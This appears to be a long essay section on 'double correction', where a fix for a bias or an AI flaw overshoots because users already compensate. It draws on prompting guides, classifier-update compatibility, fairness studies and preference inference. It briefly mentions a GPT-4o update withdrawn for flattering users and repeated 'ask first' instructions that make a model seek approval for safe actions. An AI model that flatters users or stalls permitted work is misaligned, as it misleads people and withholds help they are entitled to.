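Tests of language-model assistants built specifically to debias their users are hard to find. Recent studies mostly test how language models affect people's biases, or whether the models can predict those biases. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) examined 2,013 actions by software developers. Of the actions involving a language model, 53.7 per cent showed a cognitive bias, a higher share than among other actions. This doesn't establish that the models caused the biases, because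 developers may use them for work in which biases are more common.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment better suited to studying double correction. Participants answered ten yes-or-no reasoning questions and rated their confidence, then revised both after seeing a model's answer. Some also saw how confident the model was. Researchers can compare the answers and ratings from before and after to check whether someone who started out well calibrated became overconfident or underconfident.

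A debiasing assistant might use the kind of prediction studied in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026). Such predictions could be accurate for most people but still wrong for someone who already compensates for their bias.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies recruited people known to be compensating for a bias already, or taught people to do so before introducing the AI. *When can AI reduce individuals' anchoring bias* (2022) comes closest. In its experiments on corporate credit ratings, people's accuracy depended on their own debiasing efforts. But the paper studied how people adjusted when they saw the AI's advice rather than a habit of correction they already had.

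*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) tested an assistant for planning day trips on simulated users. Some users in the first test had an anchoring bias. No users in the second test did, and the assistant was given that information in advance, so the second test couldn't show what happens when an assistant corrects a bias that isn't there.

The chart task would suit a direct test, because the right answer is known and people usually err in the same direction. Participants would first estimate the averages of 30 charts without help, which would measure their raw bias. A random half would then practise with the true average shown after each chart, until they had learned to aim higher and their average error was close to zero. The others would practise without seeing the answers. Everyone would then estimate another 30 charts without help, which would measure their residual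 bias.

The researchers would randomly divide each half into three groups. One would get no help. For the second, an assistant would raise every estimate by the average raw bias, about six points if the results match the pilot study. For the third, it would correct only each person's residual bias. Only some participants in the second and third groups would see the adjustment. The researchers would record each estimate before and after the assistant changed it, to tell whether people stopped aiming higher once they saw the adjustment.

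If the arithmetic of double correction holds, the six-point correction should bring untrained people's estimates close to the target and push trained people's about six points above it, at least when people can't see the correction. The fitted correction should help untrained people and leave trained people's estimates nearly unchanged. The main result would be the share of people in each group whose error grew. If a person's individual estimates typically vary by eight points, her average over 30 charts would have a standard error of about 1.5, which is precise enough to tell a bias of six from none.

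A habit learned in an afternoon may be easier to drop than one a person has relied on for years. A second study could therefore recruit people who already pad their time estimates, such as the translator, and check their padding against records of finished jobs.

Testing the removal of a safeguard would need a different design. Users of an app such as one sec could agree to have its pause switched off on randomly chosen days, while the phone separately recorded how long they spent on social media. The random choice would prevent users from switching the pause off because they had a free weekend, when they might also use social media more.

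## Workarounds for an AI's flaws after the flaw is fixed

People also compensate for flaws in their tools, as most participants did when they rejected advice from the AI that leaned towards dengue. If the developer then fixes the flaw, the old workaround pushes the result past the target. In the earlier notation, the tool's flaw is *b*, the user's workaround is *c* and the developer's fix is *a*. This is the best-documented form of double correction in AI products, partly because many workarounds are written instructions and model developers publish advice on when to drop them.

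### Prompts written for an older model

A company that builds a product on a language model usually writes a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the model receives with every request. The model can often use tools, such as web search. If it searches too rarely, the company may add an instruction in capital letters to search more, and that instruction tends to stay in the prompt when the company switches to a newer model.

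Anthropic says in *Prompting best practices*, its general guide to Claude models, that prompts designed to make earlier models use tools more may make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use them too much. Anthropic recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...".

Newer models are more likely to use tools appropriately without encouragement, so *b* is smaller. Anthropic also says that these two models respond more strongly to the system prompt, so *c* is larger for the same words. Suppose that 60 tasks in a hundred need a search. The old model searches on 40, and the order in capitals adds the missing 20. The new model would search on 55 without the order, which is five too few. But the order now adds 30, so the model searches on 85, which is 25 too many.

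OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* describes a case from Cursor, a code editor built on language models. Cursor's prompt told the model to "Be THOROUGH when gathering information." This worked well with older models, which needed the encouragement. GPT-5 already gathered plenty of context, and on small tasks the instruction often made it search repeatedly for things it knew. Cursor's team softened the wording and removed "maximize" from the section's label, then saw the model make better decisions about when to search. They kept a narrower instruction to gather more information when the model was unsure whether an edit had fulfilled the user's request.

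Neither company gives figures for these effects, and OpenAI has an interest in presenting its new model as naturally thorough. But Cursor reports the steps that matter for double correction: an instruction helped, a later model no longer needed it, and results improved when the team toned the instruction down.

### From softer wording to deletion

The early advice was mostly to tone instructions down, but later guides recommended starting again. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to begin with the smallest prompt that does the job instead of carrying over every old instruction. Old prompts often spell out each step because earlier models needed more help staying on track, and with GPT-5.5 this can produce overly mechanical answers. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* similarly warns that skills (files of instructions for particular kinds of work) written for earlier models are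 often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse.

Anthropic followed this advice with its coding product, Claude Code. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026), Thariq Shihipar reports that the company removed over 80 per cent of the system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, a newsletter article based on prompts its author captured, found that the cut depended on the model. For Opus 4.8, the prompt shrank from 2,686 words to 830, or to 514 with the memory feature off. The smaller Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 kept the full rules, so one product can need a workaround for some of its models and not for others.

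"No measurable loss" shows that the deleted text had become unnecessary for those tests, but not that it was doing harm, which double correction requires. The evidence of harm is clearer for one of the deleted rules, under which Claude Code was to write no comments in code by default and never more than one short line. Anthropic knew that this was wrong for some users and some complicated code, but accepted it because older models wrote so many incorrect comments. Once the models improved, the rule was still wrong in those cases and no longer had a benefit.

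Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* gives the clearest description of overshoot. Opus 5 checks its own work without being told to, so instructions such as "double-check your answer" make it check too much. The extra checking takes users' time and money without changing the quality of the answers, so Anthropic recommends removing these instructions entirely.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 per cent and cut costs by 33 to 67 per cent in a sample of the company's internal tests of coding agents. OpenAI calls these ranges directional. They cover several changes, including simpler tool descriptions and fewer repeated instructions, so it's unclear from them how much of the gain came from dropping outdated workarounds.

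Repetition can cause double correction even when every instruction is current. OpenAI warns that saying "ask first" several times can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe, expected actions. In Claude Code, where instructions come from several people, Anthropic found requests with conflicting guidance about comments and documentation from the system prompt, a skill and the user. The people who wrote these instructions may each be correcting the same flaw without having seen what the others wrote.

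Removing a workaround has its own risk. Some of Claude Code's early rules were there to prevent rare disasters, such as deleting a user's files. Suppose a model without such a rule would destroy something important once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks would show no difference about 90 per cent of the time, and the rule would look useless. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.6 advises developers to remove one group of instructions at a time and rerun the same tests. That is sensible for everyday behaviour, but the tests can easily fail to show that a safeguard of this kind is needed. The guide does tell developers to keep a requirement for confirmation before destructive actions.

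### Flaws that change direction

A new model may err in the opposite direction from the last one, or have a flaw that an earlier model lacked, so developers can't count on deleting their workarounds one by one. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, current in December 2026, tells developers to revisit instructions like "be concise" because GPT-6.2 Astra is already more concise and direct than earlier models. But Opus 5 writes longer replies than earlier Opus models, so it may need that instruction.

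| Behaviour | One tendency | The other tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Length of replies | Opus 5 writes more than earlier Opus models | GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra write less than their predecessors |
| Progress updates during a task | Opus 5 gives them readily | Fable 5.1 gives fewer |
| Checking its own work | Opus 5 needs no instruction | Fable 5 benefits from an explicit instruction on long tasks |
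| Acting without approval | GPT-5.6 can be proactive and persistent | GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a step and wait |

An instruction that suits a model in one column may be unnecessary or harmful for a model in the other. For example, an instruction written to make GPT-5.6 check with the user more often might make GPT-6.2 Astra stop too soon. This is an inference from the two descriptions, and OpenAI doesn't report such a case.

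A single model can need opposite corrections for different kinds of output. Cursor found that GPT-5's messages to users were too wordy, while its code was too terse, with single-letter variable names. A general request for brevity would have fixed the messages but made the code worse, so Cursor set the model to write briefly and asked for more detail only in code.

The wording of a workaround affects how well it works after the model is updated. "Write fewer comments" reduces commenting whatever the model's default is, so once the default is right, the model writes too few. Anthropic's new instruction instead sets a target by asking for code that reads like the surrounding code, including how heavily it is commented. A model that already writes the right number of comments can follow it without changing anything. OpenAI's suggestion for short answers similarly lists what the answer must contain,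 such as the conclusion and any material caveat, and what to cut first.

Targets can also go out of date if the user's needs change, but an improvement in the model doesn't make them wrong. The same is probably true of conditions. "Use the tool when it would improve your understanding" lets the model skip the tool when it decides the tool wouldn't help. This only works if the model's judgment is good enough, though, and people used the capital letters because they doubted its judgment.

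### Asking a chatbot to be harsh

Ordinary users write standing instructions as well. If a chatbot praises everything a user shows it, she may save an instruction telling it to be blunt or to criticise her work like a hostile reviewer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. A user who saved such an instruction while the update was live would have had no particular reason to delete it after the withdrawal.

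Suppose a writer's draft deserves six out of ten. A flattering model would give it eight, but her instruction to be harsh takes off two, so she gets an accurate six. A later model would give the draft 6.5 without the instruction. With the instruction still in place, it gives 4.5, and she may rewrite or abandon a draft that was fine. A correction does harm when it removes more than twice the remaining flattery, and this one now removes four times as much.

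These numbers are invented, and a model may not treat a request for harshness as a fixed deduction. It could ignore the request or invent faults to satisfy it. The closest evidence in the companies' guides concerns code review, where the instructions often ask for less criticism, not more. Anthropic says that Opus 5 finds real bugs at a high rate and that most of its additional findings are real issues. If a developer's prompt tells it to "be conservative" or to report only serious problems, it might follow the instruction literally and report less. Anthropic recommends asking for every finding and filtering them afterwards. An instruction that once reduced false alarms could now make the model leave out real bugs, which suggests that an old demand for harshness could distort a review too.

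The problem is also harder for a user to notice than for a company. Excessive searching causes delays and raises costs, and a company like Cursor can compare two prompts on the same tasks. Someone who asked for harsh criticism expects to find it unpleasant, so she may take an unfair review as a sign that the instruction is working. She can check by giving the model the same draft with and without the instruction, or by giving it work whose quality she already knows from other people.

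Some users compensate without writing anything down. They learn that a chatbot says "excellent" when work is only acceptable, so they discount its praise. A developer who studied saved instructions would never find this habit, and if a new model gave more honest praise, these users would underrate good work.

### When an update moves the errors

An update can also invalidate what a user has learned about when to trust a system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital, so that she can enrol them in an expensive support programme. The AI is right 95 per cent of the time, and after a year she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes mistakes on elderly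 patients.

Suppose the old version made five mistakes in every hundred predictions, and the doctor caught them all because she knew where to look. If the new version makes only two, but both concern elderly patients, she catches neither, so two mistakes now reach patients instead of none.

Bansal and colleagues call an update *locally compatible* with a user if the new version is right in every case where the user trusts the system and the old version was right. An update is *globally compatible* if the new version is right wherever the old one was, which makes it safe for all users, whatever each has learned about when to trust the system. Few real updates meet that standard, so the researchers also define a compatibility score, which is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

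They tested the idea in a game. Online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80 per cent of the time. Accepting correct advice earned four cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could instead have the correct answer computed, but they earned nothing for it. Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern, such as failing on blue squares, so workers could learn when not to trust it. Halfway through 150 rounds, some workers got a version that was right 85 per cent of the time.

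Workers did better with the improved version if it made no new kinds of mistake. If it did, they did worse than workers who kept the old version, because they had to learn the pattern again. The workshop paper graphs these results without giving the sizes of the differences in its text, but the payments show how large the loss could be. A worker who knows exactly when the old Marvin fails earns $3.20 per hundred objects. If all 15 of the new version's mistakes fell among objects on which she has learned to trust Marvin, she would accept 65 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, and earn 20 cents.

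Only part of this loss comes from an outdated workaround. The worker still has answers computed for blue squares, although Marvin is now reliable on them, so she misses the four cents she could have earned on each. Most of the loss comes from Marvin's new mistakes, for which she has no workaround yet. If the update had only removed mistakes, she would at worst have been unnecessarily cautious and still earned $3.20.

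Computing an answer is always safe in the game, so too much caution can't produce a wrong result. Outdated prompts are different because an instruction to be thorough or harsh changes what the model does, which can make the results worse even if the new model is better in every respect. To apply the compatibility test to a language model, a developer would have to run the new model with its users' old prompts.

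### The price of compatibility

Bansal and colleagues then trained pairs of classifiers to predict whether someone would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay, or whether a hospital patient would die. The first classifier in each pair learned from 200 examples and the second from 5,000. The table gives each one's *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

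| Task | Method | AUC before | AUC after | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Hospital deaths | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Hospital deaths | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

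Every update ranked cases better, as measured by AUC, but got wrong at least 24 per cent of the cases that its predecessor had got right. The lowest score, 0.40, means that the new classifier got right only 40 per cent of those cases. This score is hard to interpret because a higher AUC doesn't guarantee more correct predictions overall. The new classifier can have made more correct predictions only if the old one was right in less than 62.5 per cent of cases.

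Ordinary training ignores which cases the old version got right, because it minimises a loss *L* that depends only on the new version's predictions. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, which they call *dissonance*:

total loss = *L* + λ × *D*

*D* equals the ordinary loss for a case that the old version got right and zero for any other case. If λ is one, a new mistake counts twice as much as one the old version also made. Raising λ makes the new version more compatible but limits how much it can improve.

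For logistic regression on all three tasks, the first gains in compatibility reduced predictive performance only slightly, while high compatibility reduced it noticeably more. Bansal and colleagues also tried penalties that pushed the new version's probabilities toward the old one's. These worked less well, and one of them favored repeating the old version's mistakes. Users' workarounds would then stay useful, but only because the flaws they compensate for would remain.

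A developer could instead tell users what has changed. Bansal and colleagues see this as complementary, but point out that updates may be frequent and that a classifier's changes often can't be summarised in terms people understand. Changes that affect prompts should be easier to explain, since a sentence such as "this model already checks its work" gives a developer most of the information they need.

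### When a person makes the final decision

In many public services, a person makes decisions using an algorithm's advice, so correcting the algorithm may affect the decisions differently from how it affects the advice.

Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, examine the common correction of removing information about a protected characteristic, such as gender, from a prediction. If the algorithm decides alone, it then treats otherwise similar men and women alike. But a person who makes the decision still knows each person's gender, and may believe that the groups differ more than they do. A prediction that uses gender would give her evidence against that belief, and removing gender takes that evidence away.

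For instance, suppose that the true difference between two groups is two points, that the decision-maker believes it is ten, and that she gives the algorithm's data three times as much weight as her own belief. In their simplest model, the average gaps between the groups would be:

| Who decides | Prediction ignores the group | Prediction uses the group |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm alone | 0 | 2 |
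| The biased person | 10 | 4 |

Removing the information closes the gap if the algorithm decides and more than doubles it if she does.

They also ran an experiment in which 1,241 people estimated test-takers' mathematics scores. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar people. Some of these averages combined men and women, and others were calculated separately for each gender. Women had scored higher, but participants gave men higher estimates overall when the averages were combined. With separate averages, the gap between estimates for men and women was indistinguishable from zero.

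This fits the prediction, but a second comparison complicates it. When Gillis and colleagues balanced men and women by age and education, participants shown combined averages rated men and women about equally, while showing them separate averages made them rate women higher. The separate averages made their estimates more accurate but widened the gap between their ratings of men and women. Participants had apparently misunderstood how education relates to scores for men and women, and were not marking women down against men with similar profiles. The 2023 version of the paper labels the experiment "preliminary and incomplete".

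The decision-maker has a bias of her own, and the information about gender happened to offset it, much as overconfidence can offset impatience. She isn't working around a flaw in the algorithm, so neither the model nor the experiment shows compensation. The result does show that the people using an algorithm matter, because a correction can fix the algorithm without fixing their decisions.

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, come closer to compensating. They use an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of these decisions. They estimated that the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 per cent between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for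 investigation, compared with 9 per cent in the workers' decisions. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole case and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations.

County officials called the research hypothetical because workers can always override the tool. The objection is partly fair, since nobody observed the algorithm deciding alone and the 20 per cent figure is a reconstruction. The gap could also be smaller partly because workers heard facts on the phone that the algorithm lacked, and not only because they were compensating for a flaw. The interviews are the main evidence that workers deliberately adjusted for the flaw, but people's accounts of how they correct themselves can be unreliable.

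The study doesn't cover what would happen if the county fixed the algorithm, but the result would depend on how workers had been reducing the gap. If they had fallen into a general habit that took 11 points off the gap, and the algorithm's own gap fell to zero, their decisions would have an 11-point gap in the other direction. If they removed a fixed proportion of whatever gap the algorithm produced, no gap would remain. If they overrode particular scores because something in the case looked wrong, they would have fewer reasons to override once the scores improved. The interviews suggest that at least some workers did this, which is the least likely to overshoot.

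## Finding a hidden compensation from behaviour

A fairer algorithm might mislead the child-welfare workers, depending on how they had been reducing the gap, and a record of their decisions doesn't show how they did it. AI assistants often have the same problem, because they can see a log of what someone did but not why. How useful the log is depends on what the assistant needs to find out.

### What an assistant needs to know

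The translator's assistant can compare the hours she enters with the hours her jobs take. The average difference is her residual bias, which is all the assistant needs to correct her estimates if she keeps padding as before. The right correction is zero whether she has a raw bias of five hours and removes all of it or has no bias and adds nothing. The comparison doesn't take much data. If the difference varies by chance from job to job with a standard deviation of five hours, a residual bias of five hours is two standard errors from zero after four jobs. A residual bias of two hours takes 25 jobs.

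Knowing the residual, the error left after a person's compensation, is not enough if she might change that compensation once help arrives. Suppose two translators both enter accurate estimates, one because she guesses well and the other because she adds five hours to guesses that are five hours short. Both hear that an assistant now checks their estimates, and both enter their guesses without any margin. The first translator is still accurate, but the second now schedules every job five hours short. An assistant that knew her raw bias and her compensation separately could add the five hours immediately, while one that knew only the residual would have to learn from the next few late jobs.

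An assistant can't use error rates to tell whether a habit is a safeguard or a preference. Beth takes the long way to the vegetarian café to avoid passing a donut shop, and she gets there every time, so she makes no mistakes to count. Someone who takes the same route because she likes the trees leaves an identical record. To tell the two apart, an assistant needs some theory of how people's reasons produce their actions.

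### Working back from actions to reasons

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the study of how to infer what someone wants from what she does. The usual method assumes that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. Evans and colleagues point out that if someone smokes every day but wishes to quit, this method would wrongly infer that he wants to smoke.

Their own method considers a large number of possible people at once. Each has a set of values for the restaurants, beliefs about which ones are open, a discount rate *k*, a level of randomness and a type, which is either naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. For each possible person, a program calculates how likely she would be to take the steps that the real person took. Bayes' rule then gives

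P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

where the last term is the *prior*, how plausible that person was before anyone saw her walk. Evans and colleagues made all values within set limits equally plausible at the start.

One walk can reveal a lot about how much a person values the café if the other assumptions are right. In the earlier example, a donut was worth 10 and *k* was one. If an assistant knew both figures and knew that Beth was sophisticated, her detour would show that the café is worth between about 18 and 30 to her. If it were worth less, she would settle for the nearer donut shop, and if it were worth more, she would take the short route because she could trust herself to walk past the donuts. Alice, the naive walker who set out for the café and ended up with a donut, must value the café at between 15 and 30.

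Evans and colleagues also gave their program three walks by the same person, who twice ended up at a branch of a donut chain and once took the detour to the café. The program put the probability that she prefers the café at 0.59, give or take 0.05. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that she prefers donuts and had to treat the café visit as random. The result shows that a person's most frequent choice need not be the one she prefers. But 0.59 gives an assistant little basis for steering her towards the café, since it would expect to be wrong about two times in five.

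Evans and colleagues then compared the program's inferences with people's. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw either Alice's walk or Beth's, after two earlier walks suggesting that the walker preferred the café. Participants also knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. The second experiment left out the earlier walks and did not tell participants that the walker was well informed. Participants, 31 for one walk and 40 for the other, wrote their own explanations, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. A newly installed assistant has no history either, so it could reasonably take Beth's detour for a mistake.

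In the third experiment, 50 people saw the same three walks as the program, and 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café. The margin was seven points either way, so the result is consistent with an even split. All three experiments show how closely the program's reasoning resembles an onlooker's, but not whether it is right. The walkers were invented, so nobody could check the inferences against real preferences. Evans and colleagues say that later work should prioritise finding a better standard than onlookers' judgments.

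### What more data can't settle

Suppose an assistant sees Beth take the long route and considers three explanations. It starts by giving a one in ten chance that she is avoiding donuts, one in ten that she likes the street, and eight in ten that she has no particular reason. With either reason she would take the long route on four days in five, and without one she would take it on one day in ten. After one detour, the three explanations are equally likely. After two, the chance that she has no particular reason falls to 6 per cent, and the other two explanations are at 47 per cent each. Further detours will make it very unlikely that she has no reason, but avoiding donuts and liking the street will remain equally likely.

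This is a failure of *identifiability*, which means that the available data couldn't tell two explanations apart even in unlimited quantity. Skalse and Abate prove that it affects people with present bias very generally. The gym example can show how. The sophisticated person in it never joins, because she foresees that she would skip the exercise. Compare her with someone who gets no benefit from exercise and mildly dislikes it:

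| | Sophisticated person | Someone who gains nothing from exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | −1 | −1 |
| Exercise | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefit | 30 | 0 |
| Value of joining, judged at home | −1 | −1 |
| Value of exercising, judged at the gym door | −1 | −1 |
| Total for joining and exercising, without discounting | +13 | −2 |

Staying at home and going home from the gym are both worth zero, so both women face the same difference in value at each choice. They will behave identically, even if they sometimes make random mistakes. Yet if value is measured without discounting, an assistant should help one of them to exercise and leave the other alone.

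Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment of the kind they study, for any set of values there is another set that produces the same behaviour but would call for a different policy if the person discounted exponentially. This holds unless the person's discounting matches exponential discounting over the first step. The proof assumes a finite environment in which every episode ends. The result applies even if the observer has unlimited data and knows both how the environment works and how the person discounts.

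The theorem matters only if the assistant uses what it has learned for something other than prediction. It can forecast whether she will join with either set of values. The choice between them becomes a problem when the assistant has to work out what she would do if she were not present-biased, as it must in any attempt to correct her.

The theorem also concerns behaviour in only one environment, and changing the environment can make the two women behave differently. If each is offered a forfeit of 2 for skipping the gym, the sophisticated woman now joins, because she can count on herself to exercise. The other woman would also exercise if she joined, to avoid the forfeit, but when she decides at home, the whole plan is worth −1.5 to her, so she doesn't join. This is why economists have paid so much attention to whether people want commitment devices.

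Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observing a person in new environments cannot solve the problem if the observer knows nothing about how rational she is. They describe a person as a *reward function*, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases. Any behaviour fits any reward function, given the right planner. Beth's walk fits a woman who wants lunch at the café and knows her weakness for donuts. It also fits a woman who wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, a perfectly rational woman who wants only to take those exact steps, or a woman who wants the opposite of everything she seems to want and is extremely bad at getting it.

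Armstrong and Mindermann's main point is that choosing the simplest explanation favours the last three, even though they seem silly. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. A program that already contains Beth's behaviour needs only a few more lines to specify that she wants to behave exactly that way. The version in which she wants the opposite is about as complex as the sensible explanation, since it only reverses two signs. They prove both claims for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.

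They argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex. It would have to include many details about her biases, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and how much those numbers affect her. An assistant trying to correct someone's bias needs the same details.

They conclude that an observer has to make *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People must share some of these, because they often agree about who is being irrational. An assistant's designer might assume that people rarely walk further for no reason, or that a rule someone makes in advance reflects her wishes better than what she does at the donut shop door. The first assumption seems safe enough. The second favours her earlier preferences over her later ones. Besharov called that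 choice somewhat arbitrary, and no amount of recorded behaviour can settle it.

Inference can still work. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality (2026)* recounts earlier findings that an explicit model of people's irrationality can improve inferences about what they want, compared with treating them as rational. For example, when Beth's discounting is modelled, her detour puts both a lower and an upper limit on how much she values the café. If she didn't discount, walking there would show only that she valued it more than a donut. These limits are correct only if the model of her irrationality is correct.

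Economists also study this problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a condition from van der Laan and colleagues under which an observer can recover a person's rewards exactly. The observer must already know a way of behaving that has an expected reward of zero in every situation, which is again an assumption from outside the data. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still learning to act well, as the translator was while she was working out her margin. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring such a person's preferences and show that other methods can't have any.

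### Seeing choices without their results

An assistant may see what someone chooses but not how it turned out. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that this can hide a bias completely. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that each succeed with some unknown probability, and learns from the results as she perceives them. Suppose she chooses restaurants and remembers half of her bad meals as good. A restaurant that is good 40 per cent of the time seems good 70 per cent of the time, so she returns to it as often as someone with an accurate memory would return to one that really was good 70 per cent of the time. Someone who sees only where she eats can't tell whether the restaurants are good or she is misremembering bad meals. In simulations, several methods of classifying users from their choices were right half the time, the same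 as guessing.

An observer who also saw the true results could gradually tell the two apart. For a scheduling assistant, this is a strong reason to record how long jobs took as well as what the translator entered. True results are harder to get for a restaurant recommender, because only the diner knows whether she enjoyed her meal.

Biechy and colleagues then ask whether an observer could find a bias by interfering. They consider a user with confirmation bias, who discounts bad results from an option she is already confident about. The observer makes that option fail repeatedly, and a biased user keeps returning to it after an unbiased one would have given up. In the simulations, the observer could tell the two types apart about 95 per cent of the time after 16 rounds if it could also force the user to keep choosing the option, or after 27 rounds if she chose freely. The drawback is that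 unbiased users went through about 16 failures when their choices were forced and ten when they were free.

Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice, and they want a strict ban on inventing outcomes. Forced failures also reveal nothing about some biases, such as when the user overlooks some of her good meals regardless of what she expected. No human users took part, so the figures of 16 and 27 come from assumptions about how people learn. Nobody has yet shown whether a user's choices could reveal a confirmation bias without any interference.

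### When a compensation slips by itself

An observer can sometimes find a hidden compensation without interfering. If a person's compensation takes effort, it may fail when she is hurried or distracted, and her raw bias then shows. In Petty and colleagues' second experiment, for example, the speaker's likability swayed distracted readers but hardly affected careful ones. If the translator usually enters fifteen hours but enters eleven for similar jobs when a client is waiting on the phone, she probably adds the padding deliberately and had no time to do so.

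If she enters fifteen in a hurry too, the result is less informative, because she may have no bias, or she may have padded for so long that the larger figure comes to mind first. Pressure can also cause new errors. Hurried participants in the first anchoring experiment accepted more of the AI's wrong predictions, but they may just have had too little time to think, rather than a bias they normally held in check. Rushing her on purpose would also lead to worse decisions on real work, so it is safer to observe her on days that are already busy.

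Unfamiliar tasks are useful for a similar reason, since a rule of thumb such as adding half often applies to only one kind of work. If the translator underestimates her first subtitling job by a third, the error may reflect her raw bias, because she has no rule for subtitles yet. Or subtitling may just be hard for a beginner to estimate. Errors in the same direction across several new kinds of work would make the first explanation more likely, though collecting them for one freelancer could take years.

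Old records may be better. The basketball referees' bias was visible because the data covered seasons before the newspaper story as well as after it. If the translator's invoices go back to the years before she started padding, they may show estimates that were a third too short and then suddenly improved. The early estimates then show her raw bias, and the size of the jump shows her compensation. She only has to give up some privacy. This works only if little else changed at the same time, and a translator with ten more years of experience may have a different raw bias.

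A disruption can even separate a safeguard from a preference. Suppose roadworks close Beth's long route. If she likes that street for its trees, she will walk to the café the short way and eat there. If she was avoiding the donut shop, she may settle for the nearer one, as in the earlier example. Suppose she does, and that this is nine times as likely if she was avoiding donuts as if she liked the trees. That single day puts the two explanations at 90 and 10 per cent relative to each other, whereas no number of ordinary walks could separate them.

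### Comparing what people predict with what they do

Economists have ways to measure how well people know their own present bias. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) distinguish how people want to behave in future, how they expect to behave and how they actually behave. All three match for someone without present bias. Someone who has the bias and is fully aware of it ("sophisticated") correctly predicts her behaviour but wishes it were different. If she is only partly aware of it ("partly naive"), all three differ.

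In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), 100 people chose over seven weeks how many dull transcription tasks to do at various wages. They chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when the work started immediately than when it was for a later date. This corresponds to a present-bias factor, β, of 0.83. In this model, people multiply the value of anything that isn't immediate by β, so a β of one would mean no present bias. Participants also predicted their own later choices. According to an abstract of the paper on Rabin's website, they understood only 9 to 18 per cent of their present bias.

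Carrera and colleagues found a larger bias and more awareness of it among 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members forecast how often they would visit over the next four weeks if they were paid different amounts per visit, and the researchers then counted their visits. The estimated β was 0.55, but members acted as if they believed it was 0.84, so on average they were aware of about a third of their bias.

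The study also measured how much members wanted to change their own behaviour. Suppose someone expects to go eight times. A small rise in the payment, say a dollar a visit, should be worth about eight dollars to her. If she will pay ten for it, the other two dollars are presumably what a stronger reason to go is worth to her. On average, members valued extra visits by their future selves at $1.78 to $3.00 each.

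These results are some evidence against the worry about double correction, at least for present bias. If people compensated for exactly the part of their bias that they knew about, the transcription workers would have removed less than a fifth of it and the gym members about a third. A full correction harms only people who have already removed more than half of their bias, so it would have helped the average person in both groups. But awareness can change quickly. Estimated awareness was 49 per cent among gym members who were told how often they had gone in the past and that members tend to overestimate their visits, compared with 30 per cent among those who were not. An assistant that tells people about a bias and then corrects it in full could therefore push them towards the point where the correction does harm.

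However, a person can be aware of a bias without compensating for it, and the method misses people whose safeguards work. Beth wants to eat at the café, expects to, and does. All three measures agree, so she appears to have no present bias. To find her safeguard, an assistant would have to ask what she would do on the short route, or see what she does when she takes it.

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied social media use on people's own phones. The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026) describes the experiment, which had 1,933 participants. Some could set daily time limits for each app, which they usually couldn't override immediately. Others received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Allcott and colleagues report that the limits reduced use substantially and that people were only partly aware of their self-control problems.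 In their model, these problems account for 31 per cent of social media use.

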